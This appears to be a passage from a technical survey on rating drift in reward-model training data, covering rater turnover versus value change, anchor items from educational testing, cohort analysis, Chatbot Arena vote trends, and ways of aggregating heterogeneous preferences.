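With 100 new raters and $\tau_a = \tau_c$, the model attributes 99% of the shift to the date, because the penalty for moving one date term is smaller than for moving a hundred rater terms. If the developer assumes that date terms are a tenth the size of rater terms, the date's share falls to 50%, and at a twentieth it falls to 20%. The labels are the same in all three cases, so the share depends on the penalty settings, and the 99% result is not evidence that people changed their minds.

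Having some raters work in both rounds makes it possible to tell population change from value change. If a returning rater's term falls by $k$ and the round 2 date term rises by $k$ to compensate, their round 1 prediction also changes unless the round 1 date term rises by $k$ too. Raising both date terms by $k$ leaves their difference unchanged. In principle, one returning rater is enough if everybody shifts by the same amount. The rounds can also be linked in a chain, with some people working in rounds 1 and 2 and others in rounds 2 and 3.

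In practice, one person's answers are too noisy to show whether that person's preferences have shifted. When a rate falls from 70% to 60%, the standard error of the measured change is about $\sqrt{0.45/n}$ for $n$ answers per round, so the 10-point fall is twice its standard error only when each round has 180 answers. The developer can get these from 180 returning raters who each judge one relevant pair per round, but this measures only their average shift. Measuring one rater's shift takes 180 answers per round from that rater.

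### What each design can separate

The table applies five designs to the mixed example, in which the pooled rate falls by 20 points. The two rounds are equally large.

| Inputs to the reward model | Where the fall goes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Date only | All of it to the date, as if everybody had changed their mind | Dates |
| Group only | About 15 points to the new mix of groups; the rest remains as prediction error | Each rater's group |
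| Rater only | All of it to the new raters, if nobody returns; a returning rater who changed gets one average preference | Rater IDs |
| Rater plus date | Returning raters' shared shift to the date, and the rest to who is rating | Rater IDs, dates, and raters who work in several rounds |
| Rater-specific drift | Each returning rater's own shift to that rater, and the rest to who is rating | The same, with many labels from each returning rater in every round |

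The group-only model is inaccurate because it must use the same rate for group A in both rounds. Group A supplied twice as many labels in round 1 as in round 2, so its fitted rate is about 67%, and the predicted totals are 59% for round 1 and 45% for round 2.

Adding a single date term to the rater terms assumes that everyone changes by the same amount. In the example, only group A changed. If equal numbers of people return from each group, the fitted date term will be around $-0.22$, which understates the change in group A and implies a change in group B that never happened. Separate date terms for the two groups would fix this, as long as people return from both.

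Modeling drift separately for each rater drops that assumption but requires more labels. A compromise is to shrink each rater's drift toward the average drift of the returning raters. Where raters return, the labels determine that average, so the split between population change and value change no longer depends on the shrinkage. The shrinkage will still understate unusual changes in individual raters.

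### Old items and new raters

An anchor comparison is an identical pair of responses judged again in a later collection round. Because the responses are the same, a change in the labels can't be due to newer chatbots writing different ones, but it could still be due to a change in who is rating. The deposit question is an anchor comparison, and its falling rate was still ambiguous.

| | New raters | Returning raters |
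|---|---|---|
| New pairs | Items, people or values may have changed | Items or values may have changed |
| Anchor comparisons | People or values may have changed | The same people judge the same pair differently |

Testing organizations have long used anchor items because they need this year's essay scores to mean the same as last year's. In trend scoring, they have current raters rescore a sample of old papers. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022), in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time*, found that the usual statistics for comparing the two sets of scores can mislead because they ignore how the organization picked the papers.

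*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an example in which the same rater behavior looks stricter or more lenient depending on which papers are rescored. Papers are scored 1 or 2, and whatever a paper scored the first time, it has an even chance of either score the second time. If the sample contains 50 papers that first scored 1 and 50 that first scored 2, the average is 1.5 both times. With 10 and 90, the average drops from 1.9 to 1.5 and the new raters look stricter. With 80 and 20, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and they look more lenient.

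A developer can easily make the same mistake with preferences. Suppose each round 1 pair has one label, and any rater would choose the cautious response 70% of the time. The developer then picks anchors only from pairs labeled "cautious", perhaps because those pairs look clear-cut. The share of cautious labels among the anchors is therefore 100% in round 1. In round 2 it will be about 70%, a 30-point fall with no change in the raters or their values.

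One solution is to draw the anchors at random from all the old pairs. Donoghue and Sgammato recommend another, which needs a second score from round 1 for some of the papers. Among papers with the same first score, they compare the second scores from the original raters with those from the later raters. In the preference example, original raters giving a second opinion on the "cautious" pairs would also agree only 70% of the time, so the apparent fall would disappear. In simulations with no real drift, the usual paired test produced far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of papers at each score. The corrected tests produced false alarms in about 2% of cases, however the papers were chosen.

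Trend scoring suits testing organizations because they don't need to know why scores have changed. The scoring guide defines what an essay deserves, so a departure from last year's standard is an error, whether it comes from new raters or from old raters who have changed how they score. There is no such guide for how cautious a chatbot should be about lawsuits, so the cause of a change matters, and having new raters score old items can't reveal it.

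### Models of a rater's severity

Educational testing also has models for separating the rater from the thing rated. The most common is the many-facet Rasch model. With only two possible scores, pass and fail, the probability that rater $i$ passes examinee $j$ on task $q$ is

$$P_{ijq} = \sigma(\theta_j - \beta_q - \gamma_i),$$

where $\theta_j$ is the examinee's ability, $\beta_q$ is the task's difficulty, and $\gamma_i$ is the rater's severity. The form is close to the Bradley-Terry model, with differences inside a logistic function.

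To allow for drift, researchers first added a term for the time of scoring, which captures the average change across raters but not who changed. Later models give each rater a separate severity $\gamma_{it}$ for every period. If the periods are independent, each estimate rests on few scores. A further refinement ties every severity to the one before:

$$\gamma_{it} \sim \mathcal{N}(\gamma_{i,t-1},\, \sigma_i^2).$$

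The more erratic a rater is, the larger $\sigma_i$ is. In one test of this model, ten raters scored 134 student essays over four days, and five others scored them under special instructions. Three of the five had to become stricter, become more lenient, or go back and forth from day to day. The estimated severities followed these instructions, and the model also identified a rater among the first ten whose standard changed every day. Conditions were favourable because every rater worked on all four days and received the essays in random order.

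A rater's severity cancels out of pairwise labels, as the offset in PEBS does. But the same chain can describe a rater's weights on a frozen reward basis, such as the weight on caution, which makes it a practical way to model rater-specific drift.

#### How many raters have to return

Exams usually have new examinees every year, so old and new scores can be linked only through raters and tasks that appear in both years. Uto (2020), in *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model*, explains that at least two of the three elements (examinees, tasks and raters) must partly overlap between the two exams. In preference data, prompts correspond to tasks and responses to the examinees' work.

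O'Neill (1999), in *Adjusting for Rater Severity Over Time*, shows that when the overlap is small, it can be unclear which raters have changed. Four raters return, and two of them, A and C, now seem more lenient compared with B and D. Either A and C have become more lenient or B and D have become stricter, and the new scores fit both explanations equally well. O'Neill suggests checking the raters' records, since those who were steady in the past have probably stayed so, and bringing back enough raters for the ones who changed to stand out. The same ambiguity arises with preferences when returning raters judge only new pairs. If all four used to agree but A and C now choose the cautious response more often than B and D, the labels don't show which two have changed. A few anchor comparisons would help to identify them.

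Uto used simulations to measure how much overlap between two tests is enough to link them. Linking counted as successful when the error was no larger than it would be if the two tests had drawn on identical populations. The new examinees were weaker than the model's starting assumptions implied, and with too little overlap, shrinkage again kept the estimates near those assumptions.

| Simulated test | Share of possible scores missing | Smallest overlap that worked |
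|---|---|---|
| 100 examinees, 10 tasks, 10 raters | None | 1 rater and 2 tasks |
| 100 examinees, 10 tasks, 10 raters | 80% | 6 raters and tasks in total |
| 1,000 examinees, 5 tasks, 20 raters | 80% | 10 in total |
| 1,000 examinees, 5 tasks, 20 raters | 90% | 12 in total |

When about half of the common raters and tasks had drifted slightly, one or two more were needed. Preference datasets are much sparser than any of these tests, since a typical pair gets one label from a pool of dozens or thousands of raters. The exact numbers therefore don't apply to them, but it still holds that the smaller the fraction of the data each rater labels, the more raters and pairs the rounds need to have in common.

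### Cohort replacement

Sociologists face the same problem when they study whole countries. In 1972, more than 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of US adults, dropped the question. Support can fall because people change their minds or because people with the old view die and younger people take their place, which sociologists call cohort replacement. Vaisey (2023), in *How common is opinion change*, attributes about 85% of the change to replacement.

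Most rounds of such surveys question different people, so no respondent links them. Researchers use the year of birth instead, since it never changes. In the simplest version, they fit the average answer as

$$\bar y = b_0 + b_1 \times \text{survey year} + b_2 \times \text{birth year}.$$

The change within birth cohorts is $b_1$ times the number of years elapsed, and replacement contributes $b_2$ times the change in the population's average birth year. If answers rise by 0.3 points a year within cohorts and by 0.5 points for each later year of birth, and the average birth year rises by 12 over 20 years, each cause contributes 6 points. In a calculation of this kind, both causes contributed substantially to the decline of traditional views on gender roles in the US between 1972 and 1988.

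The method assumes the people born in 1950 are much the same group in every survey, which is reasonable for a country, apart from deaths and migration. A developer could group raters by hiring year in the same way, but hiring cohorts lose members far faster, and raters may leave because of their views.

The alternative is to interview the same people repeatedly. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from people whom the General Social Survey interviewed three times over four years, between 2006 and 2014. They compared two accounts of why a person's answer changes. In one, people update their views and the new answer becomes the starting point for the next. In the other, each person has a settled disposition and the answers fluctuate around it. The accounts differ in how to predict the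 third answer, $y_3$, from the first two:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \beta\,\big[\varphi\,y_2 + (1-\varphi)\,y_1\big].$$

It takes more than two interviews to tell whether people have settled dispositions or are updating their views. If their dispositions are settled, the first two answers predict the third equally well and $\varphi$ is 0.5. If they are updating, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and $\varphi$ moves toward 1.

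When asked a second time whether abortion should be legal after rape, 257 of 2,259 people gave a different answer. If all these changes were temporary fluctuations, we would expect about half of these people, 129, to repeat the new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change. Kiley and Vaisey found no evidence of updating for 75 of the 183 measures, and lasting change did not exceed 5% of the sample for any measure.

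Gay marriage was one exception. Support for gay marriage and for legal marijuana both rose in those years, but many individuals changed their minds on gay marriage, while the change on marijuana came mainly from cohort replacement. Updating was strongest for confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. It was concentrated in the group whose interviews spanned the change of president, for whom the same question came to refer to a different administration.

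These findings make a rapid change of values among adult raters less plausible as a first explanation, at least on moral and political questions. The evidence is limited, though, because if everyone moves by the same amount, the intercept $\alpha$ absorbs the shift and $\varphi$ doesn't reflect it. The date term in a reward model is meant to capture such shared shifts. Opinions about chatbots may also behave more like confidence in the president than like views on abortion, because what people compare an answer with keeps changing. Longer studies also give attitudes more time to change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) draws on six long-running panels and cites growing evidence that attitudes change after major transitions in people's lives, which a four-year panel may miss.

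### Calendar date and time on the job

Returning raters separate the date from the identity of the rater, but they also gain experience between rounds. They learn the guidelines, get bored, or get used to better chatbots. Let $J$ be the date a rater joined, $E$ the time they have spent on the job, and $T$ the calendar date. Then $T = J + E$, and for any number $k$,

$$\lambda J + \varepsilon E + \gamma T = (\lambda+k)\,J + (\varepsilon+k)\,E + (\gamma-k)\,T.$$

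Trends in joining date and experience can therefore replace a steady trend in calendar time without changing any prediction. The proof has the same form as the one for raters who never return, but here the problem remains even when raters do return.

Suppose everyone in group A joined in January, when the group's lead for the cautious response was $+0.85$, and the lead fell by 0.04 a month to $+0.41$ in December. If the cause is a change in public opinion, recruits who join in December from the same population should start at about $+0.41$. If the cause is the raters' experience, they should start at $+0.85$. New recruits are therefore useful in addition to returning raters, but only if the vendor still recruits the same kind of people. If the December recruits come from a more cautious population, they could start at $+0.85$ even though public opinion has shifted.

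Sociologists call this the age-period-cohort problem. A person's age is the current year minus the year of birth, so, as Vaisey describes it, there are three effects but only two real variables to estimate them. A common response, also in Vaisey's slides, is a model that assumes period and cohort effects are normally distributed. Like shrinkage on rater and date terms, this model gives a single answer partly because of its assumptions about how large the effects are.

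Sudden changes are easier to attribute to a cause than steady trends. If raters who join in different months all become less cautious in their third week, experience is the likely cause. If they all change in the same week of June, whatever their experience, the likely cause is something that happened around that time. A developer may also assume that the effects of experience level off after, say, three months, and estimate the date term using only labels that raters give after that point. The labels can only partly support this assumption.

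Experience can affect judgments within hours. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* studied medical exams in which examiners scored recorded performances along with live ones. The same recordings scored 1.3 points (6.2%) lower when they came late in the sequence. The exam's scores as a whole showed no significant linear trend, so the fixed recordings revealed a change that the ordinary scores had not. The examiners' values are unlikely to have changed in an afternoon, yet a date term would record this as a value change.

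### Raters who come back and raters who leave

The shift among returning raters is an estimate for all the original raters only if those who left would have shifted equally. Suppose 40% of group A's members return and their rate has fallen by 4 points, while those who left would have fallen by 14. The change for the whole original group is

$$0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 14 = 10 \text{ points},$$

and the developer sees 4. Such a gap could arise if people who no longer agree with the guidelines quit, or if the vendor dismisses raters whose answers have begun to differ from everybody else's. The model would then blame the new raters for most of a change that the old ones had also undergone.

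The developer can compare the round 1 labels of raters who stayed with those of raters who left. The rater terms account for a difference between these labels, so that difference alone doesn't bias the date term. The date term would be biased if the two groups changed differently after round 1, which can't be measured from round 1 labels. The developer could measure it by paying a random sample of former raters to judge some pairs again, at least for those who agree to do so.

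Taking part repeatedly can also change a rater's answers. Kiley and Vaisey discuss people who form firmer opinions because a survey made them think about the subject, and people whose views have changed but who repeat an earlier answer to appear consistent. Anchor comparisons are prone to the second problem, since a returning rater may recognize the question about the landlord and the deposit. The developer can leave a long gap before repeating the question, or replace it with a similar one about a withheld final paycheck. But with a new question the rater compares different responses, which could again explain part of any difference.

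## Studies that held the raters or the rated items fixed

The clearest evidence of a value change comes from returning raters who judge anchor comparisons, but public datasets rarely include such raters. The best substitutes keep either the raters or the rated items fixed over time. The largest comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots. Some of the models on it stayed the same for months while the public kept voting.

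### Votes on unchanged chatbots

A visitor to Arena writes a prompt, reads answers from two models, and votes for the left answer, the right answer, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Chen and colleagues took the public log of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024 and kept the votes on pairs of models that should not have changed. These models were dated versions that a vendor publishes as fixed, such as gpt-4-0613, and models with downloadable weights. They dropped names such as gemini-pro, which can refer to a newer model from one month to the next. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models.

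They then fitted a straight line for the chance of a "both are bad" vote,

$$P(\text{both bad}) = \alpha_p + \beta\,t,$$

where $t$ is the number of months since May 2023 and each pair of models $p$ has its own constant $\alpha_p$. The constant absorbs how good the two models are, so $\beta$ measures only how verdicts on the same pair change.

The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), from an average of 17.1%. In 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes, it rose by 1.91 points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in each of 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

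This rise barely shows in the raw totals because the models' answers improved as the raters became harsher. Across all models, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. A model drawn from the August 2024 votes would be expected to score 78% against one drawn from the May 2023 votes, counting a tie as half a win.

### Rejecting both answers and choosing between them

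Chen and colleagues describe a vote with three numbers: the quality of each answer as the voter sees it, $q_a$ and $q_b$, and the lowest quality the voter will accept. If both answers fall below this threshold, the voter rejects both. Otherwise the voter picks the better one. A higher threshold produces more rejections but doesn't change which answer is better.

| Change per month, in percentage points | May 2023 to August 2024 | 2024 only |
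|---|---|---|
| "Both are bad" | +1.71 | +1.91 |
| One answer wins | −1.62 | −1.96 |
| Tie | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | +0.13 | 0.00 |

The 2024 figures fit this account well. "Both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points between January and mid-August, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes changed by less than 2 points, with 95% confidence.

The stronger model's share was less stable in 2023. It fell during the first months, at one point to 9.4 points below its May level, and from December onward it stayed 4 to 6 points below that level. Those months had few votes, which covered a small set of early models, so the fall may be weak evidence about voters in general. Still, the evidence for a stable ranking comes from 2024.

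A stable average can also hide changes that offset each other, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose voters come to prefer direct answers to cautious ones. The stronger model's share might fall from 67% to 57% in a pair where it is the cautious one, and rise from 67% to 77% in a pair where it is the direct one. The average is still 67%. The Arena result therefore shows that people kept agreeing about which models were stronger overall. It's weaker evidence that their preferences stayed the same on questions like the landlord's deposit, where both answers are competent and differ in how cautious they are.

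### Returning voters and new voters

The log gives each voter an identifier, so Chen and colleagues can compare the same voter's votes over time. Among the 24,508 identifiers that appear over at least a month, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.90 points a month. For votes under the same identifier on the same pair of models, cast more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points a month, but this estimate uses only 11,642 votes and has a standard error of 0.68.

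New voters also rejected both answers more often the later they arrived. Among each identifier's first recorded votes, the share rejecting both rose by 1.25 percentage points per month of arrival. When judging the same pair, a newcomer in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to reject both answers than a newcomer in May 2023.

This helps to separate calendar date from time on the job. If people only became harsher with practice on the site, newcomers in 2024 should have started where newcomers in 2023 did. Practice may still matter. Within the same month, votes that followed at least ten earlier votes were 2.6 points more likely to be "both are bad", and allowing for the number of earlier votes reduces the rise within identifiers from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month. (People who vote a lot may also have been harsher from the start.)

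Harsher voting counts as a population change when it comes from newcomers and a value change when it comes from returning voters, but both could easily have the same cause, since both groups were probably using better chatbots elsewhere. Voters did not judge more harshly right after a comparison that included a strong model, which fits a standard that changes slowly with experience better than a reaction to the last answer they read.

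#### Identifiers that follow an address

The identifier comes from the voter's network address. An office or a family can share one address, and a phone company can assign it to somebody else the next day, which weakens the evidence for a change in values. If the identifiers carried no information about who was voting, comparing each identifier with itself would still reproduce the trend in all votes, which was 1.71 points a month. The figure of 1.90 is therefore evidence that individuals changed only to the extent that an address usually stays with one person, and the log can't be used to determine how often it does.

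Voters who stop returning can also bias the estimate. Identifiers seen over at least a month make up 6% of the total but cast 29% of the votes. The estimate is too low if disappointed people tend to leave, because those who stay are easier to please, and too high if those who stay are enthusiasts who try every new model. The trend in first votes avoids this problem because it doesn't require anyone to come back. But it depends on who arrives, and an influx of demanding professional users in 2024 would produce the same trend as a general rise in standards.

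#### Different prompts for the same models

Votes on the same pair of models are not anchor comparisons, because every visitor writes a new prompt and the models' answers change with it. If people ask harder questions as they learn what chatbots can do, the same model will fail more often.

The public log contains no prompt text, only features such as language, length, whether the prompt involves code, and seven tags for difficulty. Allowing for these features reduces the trend from 1.71 to 1.57 points a month. For easy, single-turn English prompts, it is 1.30. The recorded features explain about 2% of the variation in votes within pairs. Chen and colleagues calculated that if unrecorded features biased the trend as strongly as the recorded ones, a complete description of the prompts would have to explain 23% of that variation to remove the trend. Changes in the prompts are therefore unlikely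 to explain the whole rise, but such crude tags could easily miss a gradual increase in difficulty.

The researchers checked two other possible causes of the rise. A company can change the hidden instructions given to a fixed model, which would often change the length of its answers. Among pairs of models whose answer length was stable, the rise was still 1.16 points a month. The code for the voting page also changed 56 times, and within the periods between changes the rise was 1.03 points. Across all 28 versions of the analysis, the estimates ranged from 0.97 to 2.61, so the direction is much more certain than the size.

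### A date correction for absolute labels

The results matter most for developers who ask raters whether a response is acceptable, or ask for a score, instead of asking which of two responses is better. Suppose the probability that a rater accepts a response at time $t$ is

$$P_t(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - \theta_t\big),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the threshold at that time. Let two responses have the same reward, 1.5. Raters judge the first when the threshold is 0 and accept it 82% of the time. They judge the second a year later, when the threshold is 0.5, and accept it 73% of the time. A model with no date term fits rewards of 1.5 and 1.0 and learns that the older response is better.

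When a rater chooses between the two responses on the same day, the threshold cancels, as a rater's offset does in PEBS. Models trained on choices therefore need no correction for a threshold that rises equally for all responses. NS-DPO addresses a different kind of drift, in which the preferred response changes. Its hardest simulations reversed every label, but no change that large appears in the 2024 votes.

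To estimate $\theta_t$, the developer needs items that raters judged in both periods. Otherwise a higher rejection rate could mean either a higher threshold or worse responses. Similarly, if no raters return, the effect of new raters can't be separated from the effect of a new date. Responses from unchanged models can serve as the common items. Chen and colleagues tested this on the 18 unchanged models that had at least 10,000 votes over at least four months. For 17 of them, "both are bad" votes rose significantly, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. For each model, they then estimated month effects from pairs that did not include it and subtracted these effects from the verdicts on its own pairs. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month, with three models still showing a significant rise and one a significant fall.

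A correction estimated entirely from other models removed 86% of the average trend. Developers can apply it without knowing whether voters changed their minds or new voters replaced them, but this means it can also remove changes that developers want to keep. If people now need more from a chatbot, the uncorrected rejection rate is the right measure of how satisfied they are. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting both the corrected and uncorrected rates.

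These studies also suggest asking raters every time for both a forced choice and a separate judgment of whether each answer is acceptable. On Arena, a voter who rejects both answers doesn't say which was less bad. As more voters reject both, the remaining choices come from a more selective set of comparisons. This could shift a reward model even if nobody's ranking has changed.

### One machine reviewer for eight years of papers

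When the rated items change every year, as they do in most preference datasets, a developer can compare the human raters with a rater that stays the same. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) used a language model as the fixed rater. The study covered 124,615 human reviews of 32,638 papers submitted from 2018 to 2025 to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The language model wrote 81,850 reviews of the same papers, all between February and April 2025.

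Zheng examined whether reviewers still reward elaborate wording now that a chatbot can supply it. Elaborateness is measured as the number of syllables in long words, excluding technical terms, relative to the length of the paper's abstract. For each year, Zheng estimated how many standard deviations a paper's score rises when its wording is one standard deviation more elaborate, controlling for technical jargon, variation in sentence length, and the length of the abstract.

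| Year | Human reviewers | Machine reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | +0.142 | +0.080 |
| 2019 | +0.081 | +0.077 |
| 2020 | +0.018 | +0.101 |
| 2021 | +0.060 | +0.060 |
| 2022 | +0.080 | +0.113 |
| 2023 | +0.015 | +0.071 |
| 2024 | +0.024 | +0.063 |
| 2025 | −0.015 | +0.082 |

The human coefficient can move because the papers changed or because the judging changed. The machine judges every year's papers in the same way, so its coefficient should move only when the papers change. The difference between the two movements is then the part due to judging. From 2018 to 2025 it is

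$$(-0.015 - 0.142) - (0.082 - 0.080) = -0.159.$$

These endpoints exaggerate the trend, because the 2018 estimate is based on fewer than a thousand papers and has a standard error of 0.039. In Zheng's main test, which uses all eight years, the human coefficient fell by 0.0100 a year relative to the machine's (90% interval 0.0042 to 0.0158), or about 0.07 over seven years. The result is still significant after correction for multiple testing ($q = 0.013$).

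Technical jargon lost value with human reviewers at almost the same rate, but variation in sentence length, which they also reward, did not. Zheng repeated the test with 40 random lists of ordinary words in place of the elaborate ones. The random lists' average trend was −0.0005 a year, and none came close to −0.0100, so human reviewers weren't simply paying less attention to all wording.

#### Whether the machine is a fixed ruler

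The language model may have been more familiar with older papers, because its training data probably included some of them, and perhaps their public reviews, but not the newest ones. Zheng refers to a single prompt, but Demetrio, Apruzzese and colleagues (2025), who generated the reviews for *Gen-Review*, used three. One asked for a positive review, one asked for a negative review, and one gave no direction. Each year has almost equal numbers of all three, so this shouldn't create a trend, although prompts that push the score up or down could weaken its link to the paper.

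A more serious difficulty is that the papers could have changed in a way that affects only the human reviewers' scores. Suppose reviewers care only about the research, and that in 2018 authors who wrote elaborately also tended to do better research, so elaborate papers got higher scores. If everyone can get elaborate prose from a chatbot by 2025, that link disappears, and the human coefficient falls to zero even though the reviewers judge exactly as before. The coefficient for a machine that rewards the words themselves stays the same.

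Zheng's method assumes that changes in the papers don't affect the two coefficients in such different ways. The random word lists can't fully test this assumption, because they aren't made up of words that chatbots made easy to produce. The timing is also inconclusive. The human coefficient was already close to zero for the 2023 conference, but reviewers first scored those papers in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT's release, so they can't have been reacting to it. The coefficient had also been just as low in 2020.

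#### New reviewers or new standards

If the comparison does isolate a change in judging, it still doesn't show whether reviewers changed their minds or new reviewers replaced them. Replacement is quite possible because ICLR grew from 2,784 human reviews in 2018 to 46,748 in 2025, according to Demetrio and colleagues. Even if every 2018 reviewer had returned and written as many reviews as before, they would have supplied only 6% of the 2025 reviews. Zheng's "preference drift" therefore combines the effects of changes in who reviews and in what reviewers value. The conference would need to follow returning reviewers to separate the two.

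Demetrio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 15% of the reviews for the 2024 conference may have had help from AI. If those tools rate elaborate wording higher, as the machine reviewer does, they would have raised the human coefficient, and the coefficient for unaided reviewers would have fallen more than the measured one.

A developer could apply the same method to preference data by running last year's reward model on both years' responses. If raters now favour long answers less but the old reward model favours them as much as before, the shift is less likely to come from a change in the responses. However, the old reward model has to be as accurate on the new responses as on the old ones, and the Meta data on chatbot characters show that accuracy can fall quickly when responses differ from the training data.

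Zheng's results also show that a single agreement figure can miss differences in which features the machine and human reviewers favor. The machine's scores correlated at 0.245 with the human scores, not far below the agreement usually found between two human reviewers (about 0.34, on a slightly different measure). Yet by 2023–2025 the machine was giving higher scores to elaborate wording, which human reviewers no longer did. A reward model can likewise have ordinary accuracy on new labels and still reward a feature that raters have stopped caring about, so developers would need to check the features separately.

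### The same person and the same response

A few participants in PRISM, the public dataset of chatbot ratings, scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, so a change in the responses or the raters can't explain any difference between those scores. Ghafouri and colleagues found that most of the differences didn't look like changes in the participants' values.

Researchers found 44 cases in which the same person scored identical responses from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, with an average gap of 35 points. They then read the content of each case and sorted the cases by whether a person could plausibly hold a stable preference about it.

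| Classification | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | An ordinary reply to "Hello", scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Error in the rating task | 4 | A reply that only repeated the question, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement with a statement about people who lead insurrections, scored 63 and 85 |

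By this classification, 43 of the 44 cases did not reflect a stable preference. A reward model with rater-specific drift could still treat each as a change in the rater's values, especially if it had few other labels from that rater. Shrinkage would limit this error. A third rating would also help, because a lasting change should still appear in it.

The classification depends heavily on the researchers' judgment. They decided that nobody could have a stable preference about a reply to a greeting, so they counted all 18 inconsistencies on such generic exchanges as "no real preference". They also didn't account for what else the rater had just read, which may affect a score. Because the analysis includes only inconsistent ratings, it can't show how often people are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues' own estimates of this vary widely. In one count, 20% of pairs with similar prompts had scores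 at least 15 points apart, and in a much larger count about 55% did.

The results don't rule out a change in values shared by many raters, which would remain after random inconsistency averages out. The classification doesn't use the order of the scores, so it can't show whether later scores tended to be lower, as they would if people were becoming harder to please.

### Preferences before and after an event

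People's preferences also change for personal reasons, such as a new job. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks to get realistic figures for simulated users whose preferences change after life events. The participants are unusually relevant to reward models because 139 of them reported working in data annotation or AI training. But they rated everyday preferences, such as spicy food, crowded places and taking risks, and did not compare chatbot responses.

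In each survey, participants described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks and chose six preferences it might affect. They rated these preferences on a seven-point scale, then again in the next survey. Li and colleagues counted an experience as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this measure, 17.5% of 470 experiences changed preferences (95% interval 13.2% to 21.9%). The figure was 45.7% with a threshold of two points and 6.6% with a threshold of four.

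Some of this movement is probably the ordinary inconsistency seen in PRISM. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points for no lasting reason, and the six ratings moved independently, about 18% of events would meet the definition even if the events had no effect. Ratings collected around planned events that fell through would show how much people's answers move without the event, but Li and colleagues left those events out of this estimate. They kept asking about the same preferences in later surveys and released the data, so other researchers can check whether the ratings that moved stayed at their new values or drifted back.

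The estimate counts changes in either direction, so it doesn't show whether the group's average changed. One person may come to like crowds after a trip while another comes to hate them. A date term shared by all raters would miss both changes, and capturing them would require a separate drift term for each rater.

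## One reward for users who cannot be identified

A rater-conditioned reward model computes the reward for a particular rater, but most users of the deployed chatbot have given no labels. Sometimes the developer can learn about a user from a few examples. Often the developer knows nothing about the user, or wants one chatbot that behaves the same way for everybody, and then has to use a single reward for the whole population.

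### Four stand-ins for the missing rater

The simplest stand-in is an average rater, whose vector is the mean of all the raters' vectors. With reward bases, this gives the same result as averaging the rewards of all $m$ raters, because the reward is linear in the weights:

$$\sum_j \bar w_j\,\phi_j(x,y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_i r_i(x,y).$$

If a network combines the rater's vector with the text in nonlinear ways, as jury learning's does, its output for the average vector may not match the preferences of a typical rater. Suppose each rater's vector is a single number $z$, half the raters have $-1$ and half have $+1$, and the network scores one response above another by $z^2 - 0.5$. Every rater then prefers the first response by $0.5$, but the average vector, zero, puts the second ahead by $0.5$. Real networks may not fail this clearly, but training does not test their output for a vector that belongs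 to no rater.

It is safer to compute each rater's prediction first and combine the predictions afterwards. The developer can average the predicted rewards, average the predicted votes, or put the predictions to a jury, and the results can disagree. Suppose 40% of users prefer response 1 with probability 0.98 and the other 60% prefer it with probability 0.15. Its average vote share is

$$0.4 \times 0.98 + 0.6 \times 0.15 \approx 0.48,$$

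so response 2 wins narrowly. The reward differences are $\ln(0.98/0.02) \approx +3.89$ for the first group and $\ln(0.15/0.85) \approx -1.73$ for the second. Their average is

$$0.4 \times 3.89 - 0.6 \times 1.73 \approx +0.52,$$

and response 1 wins.

A twelve-person jury could choose either response, depending on who is drawn. If five members come from the first group and seven from the second, the mean of their predicted votes for response 1 is 49.6%, so a jury with at least six members from the first group would choose response 1. About a third of juries drawn at random from these users would do so. Gordon and colleagues use the median of many juries, which favors response 2 here.

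### What an average reward assumes

The two averages give different results because strong preferences affect the average reward difference more than the average vote. If a rater's probability of choosing response 1 rises from 0.98 to 0.999, the average vote hardly changes, but that rater's reward difference rises from 3.9 to 6.9.

The argument for averaging rewards is that it takes account of how much people care. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example in which 90% of users slightly prefer a response that the other 10% find offensive. The majority's reward is 1 for the offensive response and 0.5 for the alternative, while the minority's rewards are $-10$ and 0.5. The offensive response wins 56% of the votes, but its average reward is 0.6 lower than the alternative's.

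However, a Bradley-Terry reward measures how consistently people choose, which is only partly a matter of how much they care. A rater may pick response 1 98% of the time because the choice is important to them, or because they read carefully and notice small differences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistical problems in RLHF, describes a common way to model this, which gives each rater a rationality parameter $\beta_i$:

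$$P_i(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[u_i(y_1) - u_i(y_2)]\big).$$

Labels reveal only the product of $\beta_i$ and the difference in utility $u_i$. Averaging rewards without rescaling them assumes that $\beta_i$ is the same for everyone. If the first group is twice as consistent as the second, its difference of 3.89 should be halved to 1.95. The average is then $-0.26$, and response 2 wins instead.

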